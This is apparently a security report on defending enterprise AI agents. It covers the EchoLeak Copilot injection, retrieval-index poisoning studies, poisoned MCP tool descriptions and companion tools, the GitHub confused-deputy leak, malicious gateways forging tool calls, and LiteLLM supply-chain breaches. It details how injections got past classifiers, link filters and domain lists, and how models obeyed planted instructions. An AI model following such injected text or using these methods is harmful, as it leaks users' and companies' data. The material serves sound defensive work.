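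The attackers wrote a long email covering many office subjects, from staff onboarding to leave of absence. Splitting it produced fragments close to many different questions, so the attackers didn't need to guess what the employee would ask. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying". "Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, but somebody did have to ask Copilot a suitable question, as the employee does in the demonstration video that SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* describes.

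Microsoft had several safeguards in place.

| Safeguard | Why it did not hold |
|---|---|
| Only employees could use Copilot | The attacker never used it, and the mailbox accepted text from anyone |
| A classifier screened incoming text for injections | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Copilot removed external links and images from its answers | The filter missed a less common but valid way of writing them |
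| The browser loaded images only from approved domains | A Microsoft Teams preview service on an approved domain would fetch outside addresses for anyone who asked |
| Copilot named the sources of its answers | The email asked its reader not to mention it, and the model complied |
| Copilot could open only what the employee could open | This worked, but the employee could open both the email and the files |

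The classifier, the link filter and the list of domains all failed for the same reason. Each relied on a description of bad or good text, and the researchers kept looking until they found something the description missed. Their first way around the domain list used SharePoint and required the employee to accept an invitation, so they looked for another and found the Teams service, which required nothing from the employee.

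According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the conversation so far and every file the search had returned. That is less than everything the employee could open, but the search could return the email again when the employee asked the next question.

Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the timeline from public reports in *EchoLeak* (2025). Microsoft began working on a fix in the spring, deployed it on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June 2025. The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. SC Media reported that Microsoft found no sign that criminals had used the flaw and told customers they did not have to do anything.

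Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* adds that Microsoft offered customers tags that stop Copilot from processing external emails, and planned a feature to keep it away from emails with sensitivity labels. Both measures are optional and make Copilot less useful, so a company that leaves them off presumably still has strangers' emails and internal files in one pool.

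Microsoft's general approach, set out in July 2025, assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to make them harmless through access permissions, user approval and fixed rules that block known ways of leaking data. Microsoft also marks untrusted text in the context, for instance by putting a special character between all the words, so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Microsoft says this marking makes an attack less likely but does not rule it out. The measures it lists do not include a separate index for mail from outsiders.

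Reddy and Gujral recommend dividing retrieval into trust tiers, drawing each answer from a single tier, and using the external tier only when the user asks for it. An index built this way would have stopped EchoLeak at the search, before any of the filters mattered. They ran no experiments, but the argument is simple enough to check. If a question about an internal project never searches external mail, the EchoLeak email cannot reach the answer. An employee who asks Copilot to go through the week's outside mail would still bring the injection into a conversation that may already contain internal data, so the application should handle such requests in a fresh context.

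### How few planted documents are enough

EchoLeak needed one email. Researchers who study index poisoning, the planting of documents so that searches return them, have measured how typical that is.

In the best-known attack, PoisonedRAG (2024), the attacker anticipates a question and plants texts that are built around it and answer it falsely. The early tests used simple systems that searched whole documents and passed the results straight to the model. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, repeated the attack on such a system with GPT-4o and measured a success rate of 88.2%. The rate fell to 13.3% when they split the documents into fragments and added a reranker, as most companies would. Splitting broke up the planted text, and with 128-character fragments, the best one typically kept only a third of the whole document's similarity to the question.

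Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found a similar effect with a reranker trained only on harmless text. They planted five documents for each of 500 questions and had a small Llama model answer them. Both teams then rewrote the attack to account for the reranker.

| What the planted text contains | Simple system | With a reranker | After the attack was adapted |
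|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, GPT-4o, with splitting added | 88.2% | 13.3% | 92.2% |
| False answer, Llama 3 8B | 72.6% | 34.8% | 72.2% |
| Open instructions, Llama 3 8B | 67.2% | 2.4% | Not tested |

A reranker scores how well a passage answers the question, so a fluent false passage can score as well as a true one. Open instructions score badly because they don't resemble an answer. The 2.4% figure is still not reassuring, because an attacker can surround an instruction with a helpful-looking answer, much as the EchoLeak email presented its instructions as office guidance. With one document instead of five, Yang and colleagues' adapted attack still succeeded on 58.6% of questions in one standard collection and 31.6% in another.

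*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of whether the search step retrieves planted instructions. The researchers took eleven public collections with up to 8.8 million documents, chose 100 questions for each, and planted one text per question. Without added tokens, the text never appeared among the top five results. After they added about ten tokens, chosen by repeatedly querying the embedding model, it appeared almost every time in most collections. This cost as little as $0.21 per question with a commercial embedding model.

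The size of the collection made no difference, because in a top-5 search a planted text has to beat only the fifth-best honest fragment, however many millions rank below it. In one medical collection, that fifth fragment had an average similarity of 0.64 to the question, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the average was 0.75 where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. Subjects that a company has documented well are therefore harder to poison, while questions that nobody has answered well are easy targets. This may also be why the thirteen attacks compared in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) became much weaker on expanded versions of the standard test collections.

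Chang and colleagues also ran complete attacks on an archive of real company email, with ten typical questions and one planted email for each. In a system of several cooperating agents based on GPT-4o, the planted email led to the theft of private login keys in 80% of runs. A single GPT-4o agent ran the malicious code in only 2 to 4% of runs. The researchers suspect that the agent that runs code trusted another agent's request without seeing the email behind it. GPT-4o is an old model, so the 80% is a poor guide to current ones. The findings about search go out of date more slowly because they don't depend on the model that reads the fragments, though they do depend on the attacker knowing or guessing which embedding model the company uses. Text tuned on a small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's embedding model. The tests didn't include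 rerankers or keyword search.

### Defences that judge the text

Most proposed defences examine the question or the retrieved passages for signs of tampering. Rewording the question before the search lowered the success rate of Yang and colleagues' adapted attack from 72.2% to 63.8%. Chang and colleagues found a similarly small drop, which disappeared when they tuned the planted text on several wordings of the question. They also defeated a filter for unnatural-sounding text by repeating the planted passage.

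More elaborate methods do better but are slower. RobustRAG handles the retrieved passages in isolation before combining the results, and TrustRAG groups them by similarity and looks for contradictions. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the adapted attack still succeeded 69.2% of the time against RobustRAG and 48.0% against TrustRAG. Answering 100 questions took about 25 minutes with RobustRAG and 17 minutes with TrustRAG, compared with 3.4 minutes without a defence. Nie and colleagues tested TrustRAG and three other methods against their own attack, which still succeeded between 65 and 86% of the time.

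Methods that examine passages as a group work best against attackers who plant many documents. The attack in *CamoDocs* (2026) planted ten documents per question, and it became easier for TrustRAG to catch as the number rose because the planted documents formed a dense cluster. *GuardRAG* (2026) also looks for structure across all the results, and needs no additional model calls. An attacker can respond by planting a single document, which forms no cluster.

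Keyword search is easy to add and looks promising. In *RAGuard* (2026), poisoned texts aimed at embeddings had a 0% success rate against plain keyword search at poisoning levels of up to 20%, and a 1.1% success rate at 30%. The researchers had not yet tested keyword search against PoisonedRAG, whose texts repeat the words of the question and so might rank well there too.

Nearly all of this work assumes a collection that anyone can write to, such as an online encyclopaedia, where judging the text is the only option. A company is in a better position because it controls who can write to most of its documents. It should still use a reranker, since Yang and colleagues found that it also made honest answers more accurate, but it has to rely on separate indexes to keep strangers' text out.

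### When another firm hosts the index

Many companies rent the database that stores their embeddings. By default, the hosting firm has the text of every fragment, the fields that record authors and permissions, and an embedding of every question that employees ask. Encrypting the disks protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it doesn't hide the data from the host, whose machines have to decrypt it to search.

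A company can keep the text on its own servers and send the host only embeddings and document numbers, but this protects the text less than it seems to, because text can be reconstructed from its embedding. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) describes a program that guesses a text, embeds the guess, compares the result with the target embedding and corrects the guess, repeatedly. It recovered 92% of 32-token passages, each a sentence or two long, exactly. Longer passages are harder to recover word for word, but leaking just a name or a price can be damaging. A company should therefore protect embeddings of its contracts as carefully as the contracts themselves.

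A company that rents its index from a host also needs its data kept separate from that of the host's other customers. The safest arrangement gives each customer its own database and encryption key. The cheapest puts everyone's embeddings in one index and filters each query by customer ID, so a single query without the filter searches every customer's documents. The company should ask which arrangement it is getting and who writes the filter. If its own developers have to add the filter to every query, the separation depends on them never leaving it out.

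Keeping the text on the company's own systems helps limit injection as well as protect secrecy. An intruder at the hosting firm could insert fragments or change the field that marks a document as internal, and so plant an injection without sending an email. If the host returns only document numbers, the application can look up the text, author and permissions in the company's own records before it places anything in the context. The intruder can then still hide useful documents or push misleading ones to the top, but cannot add new text.

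## How can third-party tools be limited in what they can do?

A separate index keeps strangers' text out of the worker's searches, but the text can still arrive through the worker's tools. Suppose the company connects its sales assistant to a service that looks up facts about firms, one that schedules meetings, and a code-hosting site where customers report bugs. Each service receives data and returns text that the company didn't write. Most also need a credential that gives access to some of the company's accounts. The company can't inspect the code these services run, and that code can change, so the company has to set the limits on its own side of the connection.

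### How an agent finds and calls a tool

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), developers often had to write new code to connect each application to each service. Anthropic introduced MCP as a common standard in 2024. When the project released the current version on 28 July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

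The application acts as a *client*, and the outside service runs a *server*. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, the client requests a list of the server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description, and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The client places this information in the model's context, then relays the model's calls to the server and the results back to the model.

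The outside firm writes text that the model reads before any call and after each one. The client sits between the model and the server throughout, and the company controls it, so it is the natural place for checks. In the July version, every request also carries the tool's name in its header, so a proxy on the company's network can block a forbidden tool without reading the rest of the request.

### Descriptions, results and later changes

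In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs described *tool poisoning*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The employee usually sees only the tool's name, but the model reads the description as soon as the client loads it. A poisoned tool can therefore affect a task even if the model never calls that tool.

An injection can also arrive in a tool's result, either because the server is malicious or because a legitimate server passes on a stranger's text, as the code-hosting site does when it returns a customer's bug report. Vetting the vendor helps only against malicious servers. It is safer to treat results as the split assistant treats enquiries, and let only checked, fixed-format fields reach the worker. MCP lets a server declare a format for its results, and clients should check results against it, but the server's operator chooses that format and may include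 free text. The company should therefore write its own narrower format. For example, the worker may need only a country code and a number of employees from the firm lookup.

The third opening is that a tool's description can change after a company has approved it. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change, and the rules in *Tools* don't require the client to ask for approval again. In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues found a similar weakness in LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents. Some tools in these kits can fetch their descriptions from a remote server when the agent starts, so a reviewer who reads the code sees only a harmless placeholder.

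A client can catch such changes with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the text does. The client hashes each tool's name, description and schema at approval, compares the hashes whenever it fetches the tool list, and disables a changed tool until a person has read the new version. It should hash each tool separately, because a server may show different tools to users with different permissions. The company can also have its own developers write the descriptions, which keeps the vendor's wording out of the model's context. But the operator can still change the code behind an unchanged description, so the tool's results need their own check.

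*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these attacks work by running 2,000 of them through working MCP servers against ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. After each attack, it checked the test environment to see whether the attacker had achieved the goal, such as altering a file. The average success rate across twelve types of attack was 40.35%.

| What the attacker plants | Average of ten models | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
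|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a tool's description | 20.2% | 66.9% | 48.9% |
| An argument asking for data the tool doesn't need | 76.5% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| A result that impersonates the user | 45.7% | 46.9% | 0.3% |
| A result with a false error message and an instruction | 39.2% | 65.9% | 1.3% |
| An instruction in data that an honest tool fetches | 20.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 obeyed nearly half of the poisoned tool descriptions but almost never obeyed a malicious tool's result. This is probably because the client put the descriptions in the system prompt, next to the developers' instructions, which models learn to follow. That is another reason for the company to write the descriptions itself.

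The figures for unnecessary arguments may overstate the risk, because the example that Zhang and colleagues give is an argument that takes the language model's name, which is not very sensitive. A model might be more careful with a contract. Their results only partly support their conclusion that more capable models are easier to attack because they are better at using tools. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most tasks and had the highest attack success rate, at 60.9%, but GPT-5 completed almost as many and was below average, at 37.2%. A classifier trained to detect risky tool use reduced the average attack success rate to 28.7%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%.

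Servers can also attach labels to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledges that an untrusted server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. A client can safely use an unknown server's label to add a confirmation step, but not to skip one.

### Tools that take data from other tools

Most agents load several tools into one context. One tool usually can't read another's results directly, but the model passes data between tools, so a malicious tool only has to give the model a reason to pass those results along.

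Li and colleagues, who presented their study at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, built a program that tests real tools for this weakness. For each tool, the program writes a malicious companion, described as preparing the tool's input or checking its output. It then gives an agent five ordinary tasks and records whether the agent calls the companion unprompted. One of the real tools finds financial news and takes a stock symbol as input, so its companion was described as converting company names into symbols. Agents tended to use the companion even when the model could have supplied the symbol itself.

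When an agent calls a companion tool, the tool can request data through its arguments. For example, a tool that offered to check a location before an airport search received the user's physical address. A companion tool can also alter the data that passes through it. One that claimed to check financial figures raised a stock price by 10%.

Of 66 real tools, 50 could be hijacked in this way. Companions obtained data from 48 and corrupted the inputs or results of 45. Li and colleagues counted a tool as vulnerable if one attempt in five succeeded, which is a low bar, but many attacks were far more reliable. For more than half of the hijacked LangChain tools, the agent called a companion placed before the tool in all five rounds. The experiments used GPT-4o, and newer models may be less susceptible. The researchers tested only the 66 of 281 tools that they could set up without paid accounts.

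The attack requires a malicious tool among the agent's tools, which is plausible because LangChain's documentation recommends importing tools in bundles and some marketplaces accept tools without vetting. In a context with *n* tools, data can pass from one to another in *n*(*n* − 1) ways, which is 12 for four tools and 380 for twenty. The application should therefore load only the tools the current task needs.

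The client should also check each argument. The firm lookup needs a company's name, so the client can reject anything longer than about sixty characters. A price would still fit within that limit, so it is safer to have ordinary code fill in the name from the customer record. MCP's advice is to show people the arguments before sending a call, which works for an occasional call but not for hundreds a day.

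### What a credential should open

Checks on tool calls don't help if somebody steals the credential and contacts the service directly. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. The client presents a *token*, a string that proves what access the user has granted. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, a separate authorisation server issues the token and the MCP server only checks it.

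A token has a *scope* (the operations it permits), an *audience* (the service it is meant for) and a lifetime. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) and *Security Best Practices* contain rules for all three.

| Rule | Force | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| The client names the server it wants a token for, and the server rejects tokens meant for any other | Required | One tool's operator using a token at another service |
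| A server that calls a further service gets its own token for it and never forwards the client's | Required | A server slipping past the further service's controls and confusing its logs |
| Tokens expire soon | Recommended | A thief using an old token |
| The first token allows only low-risk reading, and the client asks for more when a task needs it | Recommended | A stolen token opening unrelated data |

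Even the required rules work only if whoever built the server implemented them. The first rule, that a server must refuse tokens issued for a different service, also works only if the authorisation server supports it. A company can test this rule by presenting such a token and checking that the server refuses it.

Each tool should have its own token. If three tools share one, the company can't revoke it for one tool without disconnecting the others, and its logs won't show which tool made a request.

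The token should also be limited to the rights of the employee making the request. Many companies connect a service through a single administrator's account because it is quicker to set up. If a company has 400 customer accounts and each salesperson handles 40, an injection in one enquiry can reach all 400 accounts with the administrator's token, 40 with the salesperson's token, and one with a token issued only for the account in question.

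Short token lifetimes protect only against theft. A prompt injection doesn't need to steal a token because it acts through an agent that already has one, and the client renews the token automatically if the task runs long. Giving the token a narrow scope limits the damage from both theft and injection.

The August 2025 breach at Salesloft shows how much the scope of a tool's access matters, even without an injection. Salesloft sells Drift, a chat assistant for company websites, and many customers had connected it to the Salesforce accounts where they keep their sales and support records. Attackers stole the tokens for these connections and spent about ten days exporting data. They then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that people had typed into support requests. Google estimated that the theft affected more than 700 organisations.

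The attackers sent Salesforce valid tokens from a familiar product, so they didn't need to fool a language model or find a flaw in Salesforce. Checking each token's audience would have made no difference, because the attackers used the tokens at the intended service. Short token lifetimes would have helped little, because the attackers had also taken the refresh tokens that clients use to get new ones. Each customer's loss depended on how much its token could read. A chat assistant that records new enquiries needs to create records and look up a few fields, but it doesn't need to export years of support requests.

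### The confused deputy and the GitHub attack

An agent that runs with the salesperson's own rights can't exceed them, but it can still become a confused deputy, meaning that it uses those rights on someone else's behalf. Ordinary permission checks miss this because the agent has permission for everything it does.

In 2025 researchers demonstrated such an attack on coding assistants connected to GitHub's MCP server. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* retells it with an invented company. GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone with an account can usually file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public one. The attacker filed an issue in a public repository, asking for information from a private repository to be added as a comment. An agent handling the issue for an employee with access to both repositories read the request, fetched the private material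 and posted it publicly.

The agent handled public and private repositories in one context, with one person's access and no boundary between them. Vetting the MCP server or checking the employee's permissions would not have helped, because the attacker didn't break into GitHub or tamper with the server, and the employee was entitled to take every one of those steps.

The simplest separation that would have stopped the attack was to give the agent a token that worked only for the public repository. GitHub would then have rejected the request for private material, however the issue had affected the model. When the employee wanted help with the private repository, the application would have started a fresh context with a different token. The attacker could still have made the agent post nonsense or damage the public project, but could not have reached the private code.

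Microsoft proposes a more flexible separation, in which a policy check blocks public posting once the context contains both untrusted and private content. The check relies on labels that GitHub's server can now add to its results. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, can finish without interruption. GitHub also offers a read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable, according to the Model Context Protocol project. That mode would also have blocked the comment, but an agent that can't post is of limited use for answering issues.

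MCP's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for a narrower flaw in servers that connect clients to another service. Such a server may present the same identity to that service for all its clients. Once a user has approved this identity, the service may stop asking for approval, which an attacker's client can exploit. The server must therefore ask for the user's consent separately for each client.

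Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, offer a general rule against confused deputies. An action may go ahead only if every person whose text influenced it has permission for that action. If *I* is the set of those people and *P*(*u*) is what person *u* may do, the agent may do only what lies in

⋂ *P*(*u*), for all *u* in *I*

If a salesperson asks the assistant to update a customer record with a value from an enquirer's email, the update fails because the enquirer has no right to edit the record. The update succeeds if the value comes from a colleague with editing rights. This resembles David C's advice to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote its input, but applies to several authors at once.

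Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also prove that no filter that reads only the text can replace this rule. Two runs can contain identical text even though an authorised colleague wrote the document in one and an attacker wrote it in the other. A fixed filter must return the same result for both, so it either blocks the colleague's document or admits the attacker's.

The rule depends on an accurate record of who wrote everything the model read. The published tests on a standard agent benchmark covered only tasks that read data. The rule also can't prevent every leak by itself. Anyone may comment on a public issue, so checking only whether the comment was allowed would not have stopped the GitHub leak. Conflux has separate rules for who may see the information.

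### Rules for every call

A token's scope can let an agent send messages, but it can rarely limit them to one recipient for one task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds such limits. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against rules about the tool's name and arguments.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list says to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of those emails contains an injection meant to make the agent forward the inbox to a stranger. By the time the agent reads that email, the rules allow four kinds of tool call.

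| Tool | Condition |
|---|---|
| Search emails | The sender is Alice and the subject is the one the user gave |
| Read recent emails | Exactly 20 |
| Look up the user's Slack details | None |
| Send a Slack message | The recipient is "alice", the user's own account name; any text |

Progent blocks whatever the rules don't allow, and no rule mentions sending email, so the forwarding fails. The agent receives an error message and can carry on with the summary. Ordinary code enforces the rules, and the injected text has no influence on it.

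Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model does it.

1. Before the agent reads anything, the model writes a first list from the user's request. Here, the list allows only the search for Alice's email.
2. After each tool result, the model may propose changes. The to-do list reveals that the task needs three more tools, and the Slack lookup reveals the right recipient.
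3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new lists. If *A*(*L*) is the set of calls that a list *L* allows, a new list *L*′ takes effect automatically only when *A*(*L*′) ⊆ *A*(*L*), meaning that it allows nothing new.
4. Any other change needs approval. Limiting Slack messages to one recipient goes through automatically, but adding a tool does not.

An injection may succeed against the model that writes the rules, but the solver will still detect that the new list permits more than the old one. In tests, only 6% of changes needed approval, and the success rate of attacks on one benchmark fell from 39.9% to 1.0%.

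Much of the protection depends on the approval step. In the example, the person has to allow three new tools because an email asked for them, and an attacker's email could make a similar request. A developer can also set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which removes the protection. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* adds that Progent depends on correct rules and covers only tool calls, so it doesn't stop an attack on the text of an answer. The Slack rule has the same gap on a smaller scale. It fixes who receives the message but allows any text, so an injection could still falsify the summary.

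Developers can write most rules for the sales assistant in advance because its tasks are similar. The worker may send one email per enquiry, only to the address that the mail program took from the form. It may read only the customer account that the salesperson has open. A comparable rule for repositories would have prevented the agent in the GitHub attack from fetching the private code without someone's approval.

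### A separate context for each tool

Progent controls tool calls but leaves every tool's description and results in one context, where they can influence each other. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) also separates the tools' contexts. Browsers made a similar change when they began running websites in separate processes, so that one site could not read another's data.

IsolateGPT gives each third-party app its own instance of the language model with its own memory. A trusted central program, the *hub*, handles everything that passes between apps. If a user wants to email a report stored on a cloud drive, for example, the report goes from the drive app to the email app through the hub.

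1. The hub receives the request and chooses the email app.
2. The email app's model works out that it needs a file. It sees its own app's description but not the cloud drive's.
3. It sends the hub a request in a fixed format.
4. With the user's permission, the hub passes the request to the cloud drive app, whose own model finds the file.
5. The hub returns the file, and the email app sends it.

A malicious email can still take over the email app's model, but that model can't search the drive by itself. It can only make requests, which the hub and the user can refuse. The same separation blocks the companions that Li and colleagues planted, since a companion can't attach itself to a tool whose description it doesn't share. Isolation also keeps apps from interfering with each other by accident. If one app tells the model to be imaginative for fiction writing and another tells it to be objective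 about medical symptoms, neither instruction affects the other app.

Wu and colleagues compared IsolateGPT with a version that kept all the apps together. IsolateGPT handled the same benchmark tasks and took less than 30% longer for about three-quarters of requests. The slowdown was larger for the remaining quarter because each exchange between apps adds steps. Each exchange can also require the user's permission, and a user who grants it without looking undoes the isolation.

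Keeping tools in separate contexts doesn't restrict what their code can do. Some MCP servers run on the employee's own computer with the same privileges as the application that started them, so a malicious one can open files without involving the model. *Security Best Practices* recommends running such servers in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. An application that offers one-click installation must also show the full command and ask for approval before it runs anything.

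Isolation by app would not have stopped the GitHub attack either, because one server could read the public issue, open the private repository and post the reply. A company that uses such a server should connect to it twice, once with a token for public repositories and permission to post, and once with a token for private repositories and no permission to post anywhere public. The hub should pass no free text between the two connections.

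## What crosses the boundary with the model provider?

Separate connections limit what one tool can do, but every tool's results go into the context the application sends to the model provider, usually through a gateway. The provider and the gateway can therefore read more than any single tool. Whoever controls either one can also send the application any tool call.

### What goes out and what comes back

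Unless the provider stores the conversation, the application has to send the whole context with every model call, including the tool definitions and all earlier tool results. If the assistant calls the model six times and fetches a contract passage after the second call, the provider receives that passage four times. The tool definitions are less sensitive, but they reveal which systems the company uses and what a valid call to each one looks like.

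A credential is the most damaging thing a context can contain, and the model never needs one. The model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, and the application can attach the token when it makes the call. An injection can't make the model repeat a token that was never in its context. Credentials still enter the context through tool results, such as a configuration file or a support request where a customer typed a password. The application should scan tool results for credentials, though these scans detect keys with a fixed format much better than they detect passwords.

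Sending less of everything else also helps. To find out what similar customers pay, the application could send only the price, end date and payment period from five contracts instead of the full text. It could label the customers "Customer 1" to "Customer 5" and fill in any real names after the model replies. An injection in that context, a dishonest gateway or a thief who got into the provider's logs would then reach only those five rows of figures. This works only when the task doesn't depend on the contract's wording, as advice on a clause does.

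The reply contains text for the salesperson and, in most rounds, tool calls that the application executes. Anyone who can alter the reply can use every tool the application has, without manipulating the model.

### How long providers keep the data

A context can leak while it is in use, and if the provider stores it afterwards, it remains exposed to a break-in at the provider, a court order or, for some kinds of stored data, someone who steals the company's key. Retention terms vary by model and feature. The table shows the terms as of late 2026, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, OpenAI's data guide for developers, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

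| Where the company buys access | What the firm stores by default | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No prompts or replies for most models, but 30 days of both for the Fable and Mythos models | Up to two years for flagged content |
| OpenAI | Abuse logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days | Its Responses interface also stores replies for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off |
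| Amazon Bedrock | All traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days | Only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models |
| Google Cloud, for models outside its "frontier" category | Flagged prompts for up to 90 days | None for customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement |

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer "zero data retention" by special arrangement, but both limit it. Anthropic normally excludes its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Eligible customers can use these models under a newer arrangement that keeps the safety records in the customer's own storage. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice.

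Some features also fall outside these arrangements. Anthropic may keep data from its code execution feature for up to 30 days, and its standard retention policy applies to anything that passes through its MCP connector. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the interface to block such features, so a developer can switch one on and send contract data outside the zero-retention agreement without seeing an error. The company should keep its own list of permitted features and have the application enforce it.

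### What a gateway can see and change

Companies use gateways so that their developers can reach several providers with one key, switch between them and track spending in one place. To do this, the gateway has to decrypt every request and reply. The application opens an encrypted connection to the gateway, which reads the request, chooses a provider and a key, and opens a second encrypted connection to that provider. The reply returns the same way. Encryption protects both connections from eavesdroppers, but the gateway has the complete text and can change it.

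Researchers usually call these services routers or relays. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 of them. They bought access to 28 through online marketplaces and shops and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, describes their method in detail. The team connected a coding agent to each router, ran every tool call it returned in a sandbox and watched for suspicious activity. They also sent AWS credentials through the routers as bait to see whether anyone would use them.

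| Behaviour | 28 paid routers | 400 free routers |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Led to use of the planted AWS credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two routers with triggers did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking for approval, and only on projects in two programming languages. A company therefore can't establish that a router is safe with a short test.

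Honest operators can also pass traffic to dishonest ones. A router may forward requests to another router, and the customer chooses only the first. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and strangers soon added them to working routes. The decoys received traffic from 440 sessions of OpenAI's Codex coding agent, including 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

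These routers came from the cheap end of the market, much of which is Chinese-language, and the study did not cover enterprise gateways. The rate of 9 in 428 is therefore weak evidence about a gateway that a company runs itself or buys from an established vendor.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), examined 20 relays that sold access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses. But if 2.1% of relays inject code, as in the earlier study, a random sample of 20 has about a 65% chance of including none that do. The test also used only harmless, single requests, which would not have set off a trigger that waits for a long agent session.

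Wu and colleagues did find other problems. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They may have counted tokens differently or added their own text to the context. Customers can't tell which, because they never see what the relay sends on.

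### Forged tool calls and prompt injections

A malicious gateway can add instructions to a request, which makes it another source of prompt injection. It can also forge a tool call by changing the model's output on its way back, even if the context was untampered and the model produced the right call. Training a model to ignore injected instructions can't prevent this forgery, since the gateway makes the change after the model has finished.

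Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a relay that changes a single field in the model's reply and then has the same model revise the surrounding text to match. With five models from early 2026, the relay redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks on one benchmark, while prompt injection in the user's request succeeded in 42.6%. Luo and colleagues note that the comparison is uneven, because an injection has to get the model to comply, whereas the relay edits the reply itself. In a set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the visible tests contained a weakness that the relay had inserted, yet the agent's report would have shown the developer a finished task with every test passed.

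Forged tool calls and calls caused by prompt injection both reach the company's application as requests to run a tool, so the same *policy check* can examine both. A policy check is ordinary code that allows each call, blocks it or refers it to a person. If the worker may send only one email per enquiry, and only to the address on the form, the check blocks an email to any other address, whether an injection caused the call or the gateway rewrote the model's answer.

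For this to work, the check has to run on the company's side of the gateway. Many gateways offer their own filters, which help against injected text, but a dishonest or compromised gateway can skip them. The company should also keep its tool credentials away from the gateway. Some gateways, such as LiteLLM, manage connections to tools as well as models, so an intruder who breaks into one may be able to use the tools directly and bypass the application's check.

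The rules also have to come from somewhere the gateway can't reach. Luo and colleagues tested their relay against CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The attack's success rate fell only from 74.6% to 50.1%, probably because the plan travels through the relay. Rules that a model writes for Progent would have the same weakness, but rules that developers write in advance would not. Microsoft's proposed check for GitHub could also miss a forged call, because it acts only on contexts that contain untrusted content, and the gateway can forge a call without any.

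A forged call that stays within the rules still gets through. For example, the gateway could change a price in an email to the right customer, just as an injection could, and the salesperson would have to notice the change.

### Two break-ins at LiteLLM

A company that runs its own gateway avoids dishonest operators but still depends on whoever writes the software. LiteLLM, one of the most widely used open-source gateways, distributed malicious code twice in 2026.

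On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. They had compromised Trivy, a security scanner LiteLLM used when building its releases, which exposed LiteLLM's publishing token. According to PyPI (2026), the code searched each computer for credentials and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM reported that the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while the security company Sonatype said at least two hours.

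The October attack began with a mistake five months earlier, according to the company's account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026).

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents. The company soon removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter that system. It held a GitHub token that it used to propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and had the owner's full rights.
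3. The attacker used it to collect more tokens, including those of two engineers, and tried to redirect the release process to a malicious copy of the software. When nobody approved the change, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.
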